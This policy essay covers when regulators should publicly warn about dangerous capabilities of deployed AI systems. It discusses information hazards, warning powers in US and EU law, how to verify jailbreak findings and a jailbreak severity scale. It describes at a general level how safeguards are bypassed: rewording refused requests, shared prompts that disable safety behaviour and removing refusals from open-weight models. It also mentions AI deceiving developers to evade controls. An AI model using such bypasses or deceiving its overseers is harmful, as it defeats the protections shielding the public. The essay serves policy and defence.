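# When regulators should publicly warn about dangerous capabilities of a deployed AI system

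## Public warnings, dangerous capabilities and information hazards

A public warning is an official statement to everyone that a product or system poses a specific danger. Governments have long issued them about contaminated food, faulty cars, newly discovered side effects of medicines and approaching storms. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are newer and more difficult. Suppose a government laboratory tests a chatbot that millions of people use at work, and finds that it will help someone with little training plan a serious attack on a regional water supply. If the regulator announces the finding, water companies can check their defences, but some customers will stop using a product that benefits them, and a few people with bad intentions will learn which chatbot to try. If the regulator privately presses the developer for a fix instead, water companies will not know about the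 danger until it is fixed.

The case is hypothetical but close to a real one. Gliha and Freeman reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026) that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained attack plans. The official also faces a wider problem, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

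### What a system can do, and what holds it back

A deployed system is an AI system that people outside the developer's organization can already use, such as a voice-cloning service that anyone with a credit card can sign up for. The system includes the model, which is the trained program at its core, as well as the chat window, the filters and any other tools the developer has attached. Models that a company runs only for its own staff may also be dangerous, but they fall outside the definition because the public has no product to stop using.

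A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would materially help a person, or the system itself, to cause serious harm. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave four examples: enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking on a scale that could cause catastrophe, and escaping human control through deception. They thought no model then in use appeared to have reached that level. That judgement is now out of date, at least for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, built a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model,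 GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

AISI ran that test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and warned that the results do not describe the public versions. Safeguards are measures that stop harmful use of a capability, such as training models to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and banning abusive accounts. A model may have enough knowledge of microbiology to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen but still refuse to do so. A regulator therefore needs to know both what a model can do and what it will do for users before it can say how much danger the public faces.

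Jailbreaks link public warnings about dangerous capabilities to information hazards. A jailbreak is a way of getting a system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a fraudster might reword a refused request for a scam letter until the chatbot writes it. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made safeguards harder to bypass, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

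Developers' risk scales do not always separate a model's capabilities from its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies, quotes Microsoft's scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model is in the lowest tier if it offers only public information or if it does not respond to questions about these weapons at all. A single jailbreak could move a model that was rated "low" because it refused into a higher tier, so an official who receives a "low" rating should ask whether it reflects limited capability or refusals.

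Uplift is the extra harm a person can do with the system, beyond what they could do with other available tools and information. If a chatbot explains bacteriology no better than a textbook in any university library, its uplift is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming. Researchers measure uplift by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and one with, for example, only the internet, and comparing their results.

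How much danger a model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, measures how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. A model could show large uplift against that baseline while adding nothing to what rival chatbots already offer. Today's tools seem the right baseline for a warning about a single product, since a misuser who reads the notice can switch to a rival. But Bengio and colleagues, discussing "marginal risk" (their term for the risk a release adds to what already exists), point out that small increases can each look acceptable and still compound into a large one. A regulator that compared each model only with the last might never find cause to warn. Where risk is accumulating this way, a notice about the whole class of systems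 makes more sense than one about the newest model.

The risk of a public warning also depends on whom the model helps. In the version of Anthropic's policy that *Common Elements* covers, one threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one concerns state weapons programmes of moderate means. A state programme can run its own tests and is unlikely to learn much from a public notice, so the regulator has to worry about what the notice tells the first group.

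Almost everything a regulator can do after discovering a dangerous capability depends on whether the model is open-weight or hosted. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, so its release cannot be undone. The "weights" are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model answers. A criminal with a copy can strip out the model's refusals and use it to work on malicious software on a private computer, where no developer is watching. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. Hosted models are slightly stronger. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that a regulator finds in a leading hosted model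 today will be available for download in about half a year, and any protection from a quiet fix will last only about that long.

### Four acts that people confuse

Officials, journalists and companies use "warning" loosely, for at least four different things a government might do with a finding.

A public warning goes to everyone, and its value lies mostly in what people can do to reduce the danger. If regulators warn that a popular voice tool can convincingly imitate relatives, a family can respond to a suspicious call by hanging up and ringing back on a number they know. The family has no similar way to protect itself after a warning that a chatbot can help design a pathogen.

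A targeted notice goes only to those who can fix the danger or defend against it, which in the water case means the developer and the water companies. Some developers have a similar channel to government. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with the appropriate authorities when a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The paper notes that the company decides what to share and does not commit to making evaluation reports public. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts at a workshop on risk modelling favoured sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

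Some governments, though not all, can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a system without telling the public anything. The US directive that led Anthropic to disable two of its models in June 2026 did not include specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

A routine published evaluation reports a measurement without advising the public to act. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published one on the model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart, with error bars, of how often several models turned a given software vulnerability into a working attack.

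The four can overlap. An official may send a targeted notice to water companies, then issue an order to the developer, and later warn the public if the developer is slow to comply. But readers can mistake one for another. A newspaper that reports AISI's December result without mentioning that safeguards were disabled has, in effect, issued a public warning that AISI did not. The opposite mistake is to treat a published evaluation as fulfilling the duty to warn, since people who need the warning, such as water engineers, do not usually read benchmark charts.

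### Information hazards

A public warning about a dangerous capability may help someone misuse it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) calls this kind of risk an information hazard, defined as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, so the damage from a mistaken warning needs to be assessed separately. It also includes potential spread, so a confidential test report on a regulator's server is already a hazard because it might leak.

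Bostrom classified these hazards in several ways, including by the form in which the information is conveyed. Three of these forms matter most for warnings.

- A data hazard comes from usable specifics. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without the details. The thought that fission could power a bomb was of this kind. Sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible is enough to set a capable person to work.
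- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something potent, even when everyone could already have known of it. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search among them. Publicity narrows the search.

Attention hazard is the easiest information hazard to overlook. Drawing attention to dangerous material can increase risk even if the material was already public, which is the usual defence of a disclosure. Bostrom adds that the better defenders become at concentrating on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. A government warning is an official conclusion of this kind.

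The water notice would create a data hazard if it reprinted the chatbot's answers. Saying only that a chatbot helped testers plan an attack would create an idea hazard if would-be attackers had assumed it could not. Even if they had all assumed it could, the statement would create an attention hazard, because a government laboratory would have told them that this tool is worth the effort.

With AI systems, the milder hazards can also turn into the severe one. A notice about a pathogen can keep the genetic sequence from readers by leaving it out. But a notice that a named chatbot will supply dangerous instructions tells readers where to get them and that the safeguards fail, even if it omits the instructions themselves. Until the fault is fixed, leaving out details therefore protects less than it would in biology.

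Staying silent also carries risks. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues information hazards but expressly leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. An official can use his typology to check a draft warning line by line, but would need empirical evidence to estimate how much harm to expect from any line.

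### Why a chatbot is not a toaster

The case for warning the whole public varies with the capability. Recalls and drug alerts assume that the person in danger has the product and can respond, for example by unplugging a faulty toaster or calling a doctor. But if a chatbot could help someone attack a regional water supply, the people who drink the water may never have used the chatbot, and deleting it would not make them safer. The few who could use such a warning are the developer, the water companies and perhaps the police. A public warning about fraud is more useful because potential victims can learn to doubt a voice on the telephone.

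A public warning about a dangerous AI capability can also reach people who want to use it to cause harm, which is not a concern with a toaster recall. Medicines are a closer comparison because people divert and abuse some of them, so the contrast with AI is partly one of degree. But a drug regulator can usually treat readers who intend harm as a small complication, whereas they are the source of the danger when an AI system helps with attacks.

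*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that frontier AI serves many purposes. A warning about one purpose may drive people away from all the others. Even the dangerous capability may have legitimate uses. Anderljung and colleagues note that finding software flaws automatically could help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. They also explain that regulators will keep discovering capabilities late because capabilities can appear unexpectedly and new techniques can enhance a model after release. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release testing has since become less dependable because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

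The response to the discovery depends on where the model runs. The developer of a hosted model, unlike a carmaker, can quickly change its product for every user at once. On the evening the June directive arrived, Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for all its customers. This speed weakens the case for an immediate public warning, because a short delay may let the developer fix the problem first. A published warning can also be out of date by the next morning. The official still has to check that the fix works, because attackers often get round safeguards.

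The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off the copies people have downloaded. Hosting sites can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined misuser can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and businesses that built the old version into their products inherit its flaws. The US telecommunications agency NTIA likewise concluded that reversing a release of weights is not feasible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, adds that users can remove the built-in safeguards by further training. Waiting for a fix is often the best reason to delay a warning about a hosted model, but it is a much weaker reason when the model is open-weight. The warning has to help people manage a danger that will remain, and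 the people who most need it are those who can strengthen the targets of misuse.

### The official's questions, in order

A regulator should confirm that it has the power to issue a notice and that the test behind it is sound before refining the wording, because otherwise that work is wasted.

1. Does the regulator have the legal power to warn the public, and what else may it do?
2. Is the capability real? Does it survive the safeguards on the version people actually use, and how much uplift does it give?
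3. What would a warning do? Recipients may be able to take protective action, or they may only give up a useful product. The notice may prove a false alarm, a warning of a danger that turns out to be absent or much smaller than stated, and feed warning fatigue, the weaker response that follows many warnings or false ones. It may also set off a copycat effect, a rise in a harmful act caused by publicity about it.
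4. How much technical detail should the notice contain, and who should hear first? Software researchers often practise coordinated disclosure: they tell the maker of a flawed product, and publish after a fix or a deadline.
5. Is the danger likely enough? The answer turns on the threshold probability, which is how likely the danger must be before a warning does more good than harm.
6. What should the notice say, and what evidence would lead the regulator to correct or withdraw it?

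## Who has the legal power to warn

Agencies that regulate medicines, consumer goods and food have had the power to warn the public for decades, but the terms vary widely. In the US, a drug official can issue a warning based on an opinion, while a product-safety official usually has to give the manufacturer two weeks' notice first. A European food authority must inform the public when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a health risk. American AI laws contain no power as explicit as these, and the EU's AI Act has one mainly because it borrows from general product law.

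### Medicines, consumer goods and food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most freedom to warn the public. Section 375(b) of title 21 of the U.S. Code allows the health secretary, for whom the FDA acts, to publish information about food, drugs, medical devices, tobacco products or cosmetics when, in the secretary's opinion, there is "imminent danger to health or gross deception of the consumer". The section does not require proof of an injury, notice to the manufacturer or a hearing, and it does not oblige the secretary to publish anything. Its last sentence preserves the department's freedom to report the results of its own investigations, so officials can publish laboratory findings even if they cannot show imminent danger.

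The Consumer Product Safety Commission faces "unique restrictions" on public disclosure, according to its *CPSA Section 6(b) Fact Sheet*. These come from section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act (CPSA), codified as *Public disclosure of information* in the U.S. Code. The section's notice rules apply whenever the public could readily identify the manufacturer from a disclosure. At least 15 days before publishing, the Commission must send the company a summary of the information and give it a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that disclosing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the Act's purposes. If the company asks, the Commission publishes the company's comments with the disclosure.

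A company that still disputes the accuracy of a document gets at least five more days' notice, during which it can ask a federal court to block publication. If the Commission requests a fast ruling, the court must give one within 30 days. A contested disclosure would take about seven weeks if these periods ran one after another and the judge blocked publication in the meantime. The notice periods were longer, at 30 and 10 days, until Congress amended the Act in 2008.

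Reports that companies file about their own defective products have extra protection. The Commission may release them only if it has issued a formal complaint, accepted a written settlement, obtained the company's consent or published a finding that public health and safety requires quicker disclosure. Journalists cannot avoid section 6(b) by filing a freedom-of-information request, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the section also covers those releases, according to CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act*.

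The exceptions are wide enough to permit an urgent warning. The Commission can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that health and safety requires it. The notice rules don't apply if the Commission has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product, or has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule. A warning about a whole class of products, with no identifiable maker, needs no advance notice, although the Commission must still have procedures to keep it accurate. If the Commission publishes inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product, it must take reasonable steps to publish an equally prominent retraction.

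Lawyers and consumer advocates disagree about whether section 6(b) helps. Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020) defends it as half of a bargain in which companies must report their own defects, since they report more readily when they don't fear a misleading disclosure. Public Citizen's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) contends that big companies use the section to delay the release of safety information, not to correct mistakes. Both could be right, because a rule that makes companies more willing to report to a regulator can also help them keep the information from the public.

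By contrast, Article 10 of the European Union's General Food Law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), requires authorities to take appropriate steps to inform the public when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a food may present a health risk. Those steps depend on the nature, seriousness and extent of the risk. Authorities must identify the food as fully as possible, describe the risk and explain what they are doing about it. Because suspicion is enough, an authority cannot justify silence merely by saying that tests are incomplete. Article 7, on precaution, requires provisional measures taken under scientific uncertainty to be proportionate and open to review.

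In *Berger* (case C-636/11), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed authorities to go beyond this duty. In 2006 a Bavarian minister announced preliminary findings of unsafe food and unsanitary conditions at several plants of Berger Wild, a game-meat company. The company went into liquidation and sued Bavaria for damages. The court held that EU law does not stop a country from naming a food and its producer where the food, "though not injurious to health, is unfit for human consumption" (FoodNavigator, *German authorities acted in line with law in case against Berger Wild*, 2013). *Beyond Threats to Health* (Purnhagen, 2013) traces the ruling to Article 17(2), which lets member states communicate with the public about food safety. Article 10 requires an authority to act on a suspected health risk, but the authority may also name a product that fails the legal standard in another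 way, provided it respects professional secrecy.

### Two warnings from the same agency

The CPSC's handling of an infant sleeper and a treadmill shows how much the exceptions to section 6(b) can matter. Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a reclined sleeper for babies, in 2009. On 5 April 2019 the CPSC and the company jointly warned parents to stop using it once a baby reached three months or could roll over, citing ten deaths since 2015. Three days later the magazine *Consumer Reports* linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths. Its reporters could do so because CPSC staff had mistakenly released data that identified manufacturers. The American Academy of Pediatrics called for a recall, and on 12 April Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers.

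Section 6(b) was probably not the only cause of the delay. Infants die in their sleep for many reasons, so investigators need time to tell whether a product caused the deaths. But parents had been buying the sleeper for almost a decade, and they learned the fuller count of deaths through a clerical error.

In the treadmill case, the agency warned the public before the company announced a recall. Peloton disclosed in March 2021 that a child had died in an accident with its Tread+. On 17 April the CPSC told owners with small children or pets to stop using the machine, citing 39 incidents, and released a video of a Tread+ pulling a child underneath. Peloton called the statement inaccurate and misleading, and told customers they could keep using the treadmill if they followed the safety instructions. Eighteen days after the CPSC's warning, Peloton recalled about 125,000 machines, and its chief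 executive, John Foley, admitted that the company had been wrong to resist. In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of about $19 million, partly because it had failed to report the hazard promptly.

The two cases support giving a regulator some way to speak over a manufacturer's objection. They provide little evidence of how often regulators would use that power to issue mistaken warnings, because the danger was real in both. The CPSC also had unusually good evidence against Peloton, a video in which anyone could see the problem. A regulator with a transcript of a jailbroken chatbot will find it much harder to settle a public argument with the developer.

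### What AI law allows

Most of the new AI laws rely on developers to report incidents to a government office. The main rules in December 2026 were as follows.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | How fast | Is the public told? | Who may warn | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not automatically | The national authority | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
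| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | Not automatically | The AI Office, if the developer also built the system | Duty since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only through anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 | No express power | Since January 2026 |
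| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer to a state office | 72 hours | Reports exempt from the public records law | No express power | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Auditors and internal teams to a committee of the company's board | No deadline for incidents | No provision | No power created | Signed September 2026; not binding |

The reporting duties mostly begin too late to help an official who has discovered a dangerous capability. Under the EU Act, a "serious incident" is one that has led to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control and a theft of model weights, if either causes death or injury. California also counts a model deceiving its own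 developer to get round controls, even if nobody is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a laboratory gets a chatbot to plan an attack on a water supply, the result fits none of these definitions, so the developer could know about it for months without having to report it to anyone.

The official therefore needs a power that does not depend on an incident, and the EU Act has one. It covers AI systems "presenting a risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights, and applies the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the general law for policing products on sale. An authority that finds a system in breach can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority must itself restrict the system and ensure the public is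 informed. The 2019 regulation also directs authorities to publish information they consider relevant to protecting users. National authorities hold these powers over most systems, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, holds them where one company built both a chatbot and the model inside it.

The AI Act's confidentiality article obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code, but it expressly preserves their rights and duties to disseminate warnings. A developer therefore cannot block a warning by marking a test report confidential. It has a stronger argument when the danger comes from misuse, because authorities judge a product under the 2019 regulation by its normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. A developer might say that a jailbreak is neither normal nor reasonably foreseeable. That would be hard to maintain about a system that people jailbreak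 routinely, but it could succeed where government experts needed weeks to get past the safeguards.

The EU also has a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The alert goes to officials, not the public. It allows the Commission to demand documents, test the model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Unlike the incident rules, the alert process doesn't require that anyone has already been harmed.

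The EU's high-risk rules cover AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and systems built into regulated products. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2028 for the regulated products. The delay matters less for a warning about a frontier chatbot, because the duties on the most capable general-purpose models kept their original dates.

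American state laws give officials information about incidents, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly empowers an office to warn the public. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security. Both acts exempt incident reports from public records laws, so a journalist cannot demand them, but this is a weaker restriction than Section 6(b), which forbids the CPSC to volunteer such reports. A state official may therefore be able to warn the public, subject to trade-secret law, but would be relying on the lack of a prohibition, and a cautious legal department could easily advise against it.

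New York's version of these rules, the RAISE Act, takes effect soon. Legislators rewrote it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit a week later. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027. When several states collect confidential reports, one may learn of a danger that the others don't know about. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange these reports over an existing platform for financial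 regulators.

Federal law could pre-empt, or override, all three statutes, but it has not yet done so. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a law that overrides these three. Officials in California and New York should treat their state's reporting rules as valid, but check that they still are before relying on them.

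The federal government has chosen voluntary agreements. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that the companies should establish internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. None of these four layers involves reporting findings to the government or the public, so an auditor who discovered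 that a chatbot could help attack a water supply would report to the company's directors.

Federal officials may still learn about a capability directly. An executive order of 2 June asks companies to show the government powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework for these reviews is confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to publish it. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether an official who finds something alarming in a review is allowed to warn anyone after the model is released. The federal government can act against a deployed system, as its June order to Anthropic showed, but that order rested on export controls, which let officials restrict a product without giving them any particular power to explain the danger to its users.

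### Punishment without a hearing

Companies have long objected that an official warning can punish them before anyone has proved a case. The law professor Ernest Gellhorn's 1973 article *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* is the classic statement of the problem. An agency that wants to fine a company or ban its product must usually produce evidence and let the company answer. A press release can do as much damage without either step, and newspapers rarely give a later exoneration as much space as the accusation. In a notorious case from November 1959, a federal announcement that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller ruined the growers' Thanksgiving season, although most of the crop was clean.

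Gellhorn wanted agencies to adopt written rules for publicity, but he did not want them to keep quiet about urgent dangers. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended such rules the same year. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (2011), Nathan Cortez, another law professor, found that few agencies had adopted the safeguards and that courts still offered companies little protection, while the internet had made official accusations faster to spread and harder to erase.

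American courts have mostly sided with the agencies. In 1957 a federal judge refused to stop the FDA from warning people about the Hoxsey cancer treatment, a worthless herbal remedy, and held that the publicity statute required no prior hearing. He also suggested that officials might not have needed a statute to inform the public, which could help an AI agency that lacks one. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), a man sued after police named him on a flyer of "active shoplifters" although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not trigger the constitutional right to due process. A developer that lost only its reputation would therefore struggle to win an American case on constitutional grounds. It might do better by showing that the agency had broken a statute such as section 6(b).

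Defenders of early warnings reply that courts act too slowly to prevent injury. The *Berger* case shows how this delay affects both companies and the public. The minister issued the warning in 2006, but the EU court didn't rule until 2013, when the company had long since collapsed and a hearing could not save it. If Bavaria had waited for that ruling before warning the public, residents would have eaten the meat years before the judges decided.

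The reply is convincing where people face an immediate danger and can do something about it, but much weaker where the warning mainly serves to pressure a company. If a regulator names a chatbot because its developer has been slow to respond, and the public can do nothing with the information, the warning works as a penalty, and the developer deserves the same hearing it would get with a fine.

For AI, a short period of notice could meet much of the objection with little downside. Under consumer law, a treadmill stays dangerous in people's homes while the manufacturer prepares its comments, but the developer of a hosted model can use the same days to block the dangerous use for everyone and point out errors in the test. Fifteen days would often be too long, given how quickly a jailbreak can spread, but two or three would let the developer check whether the regulator tested the version that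 customers use. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, so the only reason to wait is to make sure the warning is accurate. Without involving a court, a regulator can further protect the developer by printing the developer's response beside the warning and by promising an equally prominent retraction, as the CPSC must, if the warning proves wrong.

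## Checking that the capability is real

Before warning the public, a regulator has to establish that the danger exists and comes from the product the notice will name. A finding about an AI system can fail either test. A jailbroken chatbot may write an attack plan that would not work, or one that an ordinary web search would have supplied. In June 2026 the US government forced one of the world's most capable models offline without publishing its evidence, over a jailbreak whose severity the developer disputed. Food regulators have more experience with the consequences of getting this check wrong.

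### Two warnings about the wrong food

In May 2008, health officials in New Mexico and Texas noticed a cluster of infections with a rare type of *Salmonella*. In early interviews, sick people were much more likely than healthy people to remember eating raw tomatoes. On 3 June the FDA told consumers in the two states to avoid certain red tomatoes, and four days later it extended the advice nationwide. Shops and restaurant chains stopped selling them, but people kept falling ill. Investigators then studied groups who had eaten at the same restaurants, and the evidence began to implicate jalapeño peppers, which cooks often chop into salsa with tomatoes. The FDA lifted the tomato warning on 17 July and announced on 21 July that it had found the outbreak strain on a jalapeño from Mexico.

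More than 1,400 people had confirmed infections, and tomato growers put their losses at over $100 million. Inspectors never found the strain on a tomato, although officials did not rule out that some tomatoes had carried it early in the outbreak.

In 2011, a genuine laboratory result led German officials to blame the wrong food for an *E. coli* outbreak that killed more than 50 people. On 26 May, as the outbreak filled hospitals in northern Germany, Hamburg's health minister announced that a city laboratory had found toxin-producing *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. The cucumbers did carry harmful bacteria, but on 31 May the minister acknowledged that they were not the strain making people ill. By then several countries had blocked or stopped buying Spanish vegetables, and Spanish growers estimated their losses at up to €200 million a week. On 10 June, German authorities identified the source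 as sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony, which investigators later traced to fenugreek seeds from Egypt.

Hamburg had good reason to take those cucumbers off sale, and could have said so while adding that it did not yet know whether they had caused the outbreak. Officials assessing an AI system can easily make the same mistake, because a transcript may prove that a chatbot's safeguards failed without proving that the failure gave users access to a dangerous capability.

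### How to check a finding

The regulator's testers should first repeat the result on the version that customers use, with its safeguards on, and record how often the method works. A bypass that succeeds once in 200 attempts is much less dangerous than one that succeeds every time. A specialist then has to read the output, because a chatbot can write a confident plan with a fatal error in it. Automated grading is a poor substitute. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes judging whether a jailbreak has succeeded as an unresolved problem and finds that existing methods often misinterpret the model's output. The testers should also try variations, because a developer may block the exact wording in a report and leave similar wording open.

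Next, the testers should measure how much the model adds to what people can do with other models or with only a search engine. If a jailbroken model finds an elementary software flaw that five weaker models also find, that result gives an attacker nothing new. The same jailbreak might still help with harder problems, so testers need to include tasks that only the strongest models can complete.

Testers also need to know how many kinds of harmful task the method makes possible and how much skill it takes to use. In the water example, the regulator has an emergency if anyone can type in the trick and get the chatbot to plan attacks on any utility. If the trick only gets the chatbot to explain one old flaw in one brand of pump controller, the manufacturer should handle it.

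The developer should then get its few days' notice, which it can also use to search its logs for signs that anyone outside the test has tried the same method. The developer has a stake in whether the capability is judged to be real, and whoever reported it may have one too, for example as a competitor, customer or investor. Someone who neither built the model nor reported the problem should therefore make the final judgement.

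*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a standing process for this work in the US. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, rate its severity and authorise public disclosure. Officials would then not have to invent a process during an emergency.

### A scale for jailbreaks

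In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has been developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

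| Axis | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
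| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the method into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the method? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which can be raised but not lowered. The assessor might raise it because the developer has no quick fix, for example, or because the model revealed a serious flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack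 is rated CJS-4, while a demonstration copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

How much a capability helps attackers depends on the date as well as on what the model does. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today doesn't help them, because every security scanner already detects it. Regulators should therefore date their assessments and update old ones before relying on them.

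Publishing a warning can raise the score, because a notice that described the method would make it easier to find. A method that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero for discoverability.

The main weakness of the scale is that developers wrote it and will usually do the scoring. The first axis gives them the most room for judgement. Whoever chooses the comparison tools can reduce the capability gain to zero, which ends the assessment however broad or easy the method is. The rule against lowering a score does not help if the first score is too low. Scores on this axis will also fall as rival models become more dangerous, which is the same problem that marginal risk has.

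Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, welcome the scale but argue that developers have reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Both authors have reported jailbreaks. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several developers, writes that laboratories listen but dispute how serious the findings are. Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence in October 2025 that its model would give guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals against a developer's score, and eventually want an outside body to assign the scores.

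CNAS offers a rival set of four axes that officials could use as a cross-check. Two of them, universality and diffusion, are close to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. The third, "unlocks", measures how dangerous the released material is. The fourth, "depth", measures whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out on its own, and has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's scale. An official can use either scheme to organise the evidence, but should calculate the score independently of the developer.

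### How Fable 5 went offline

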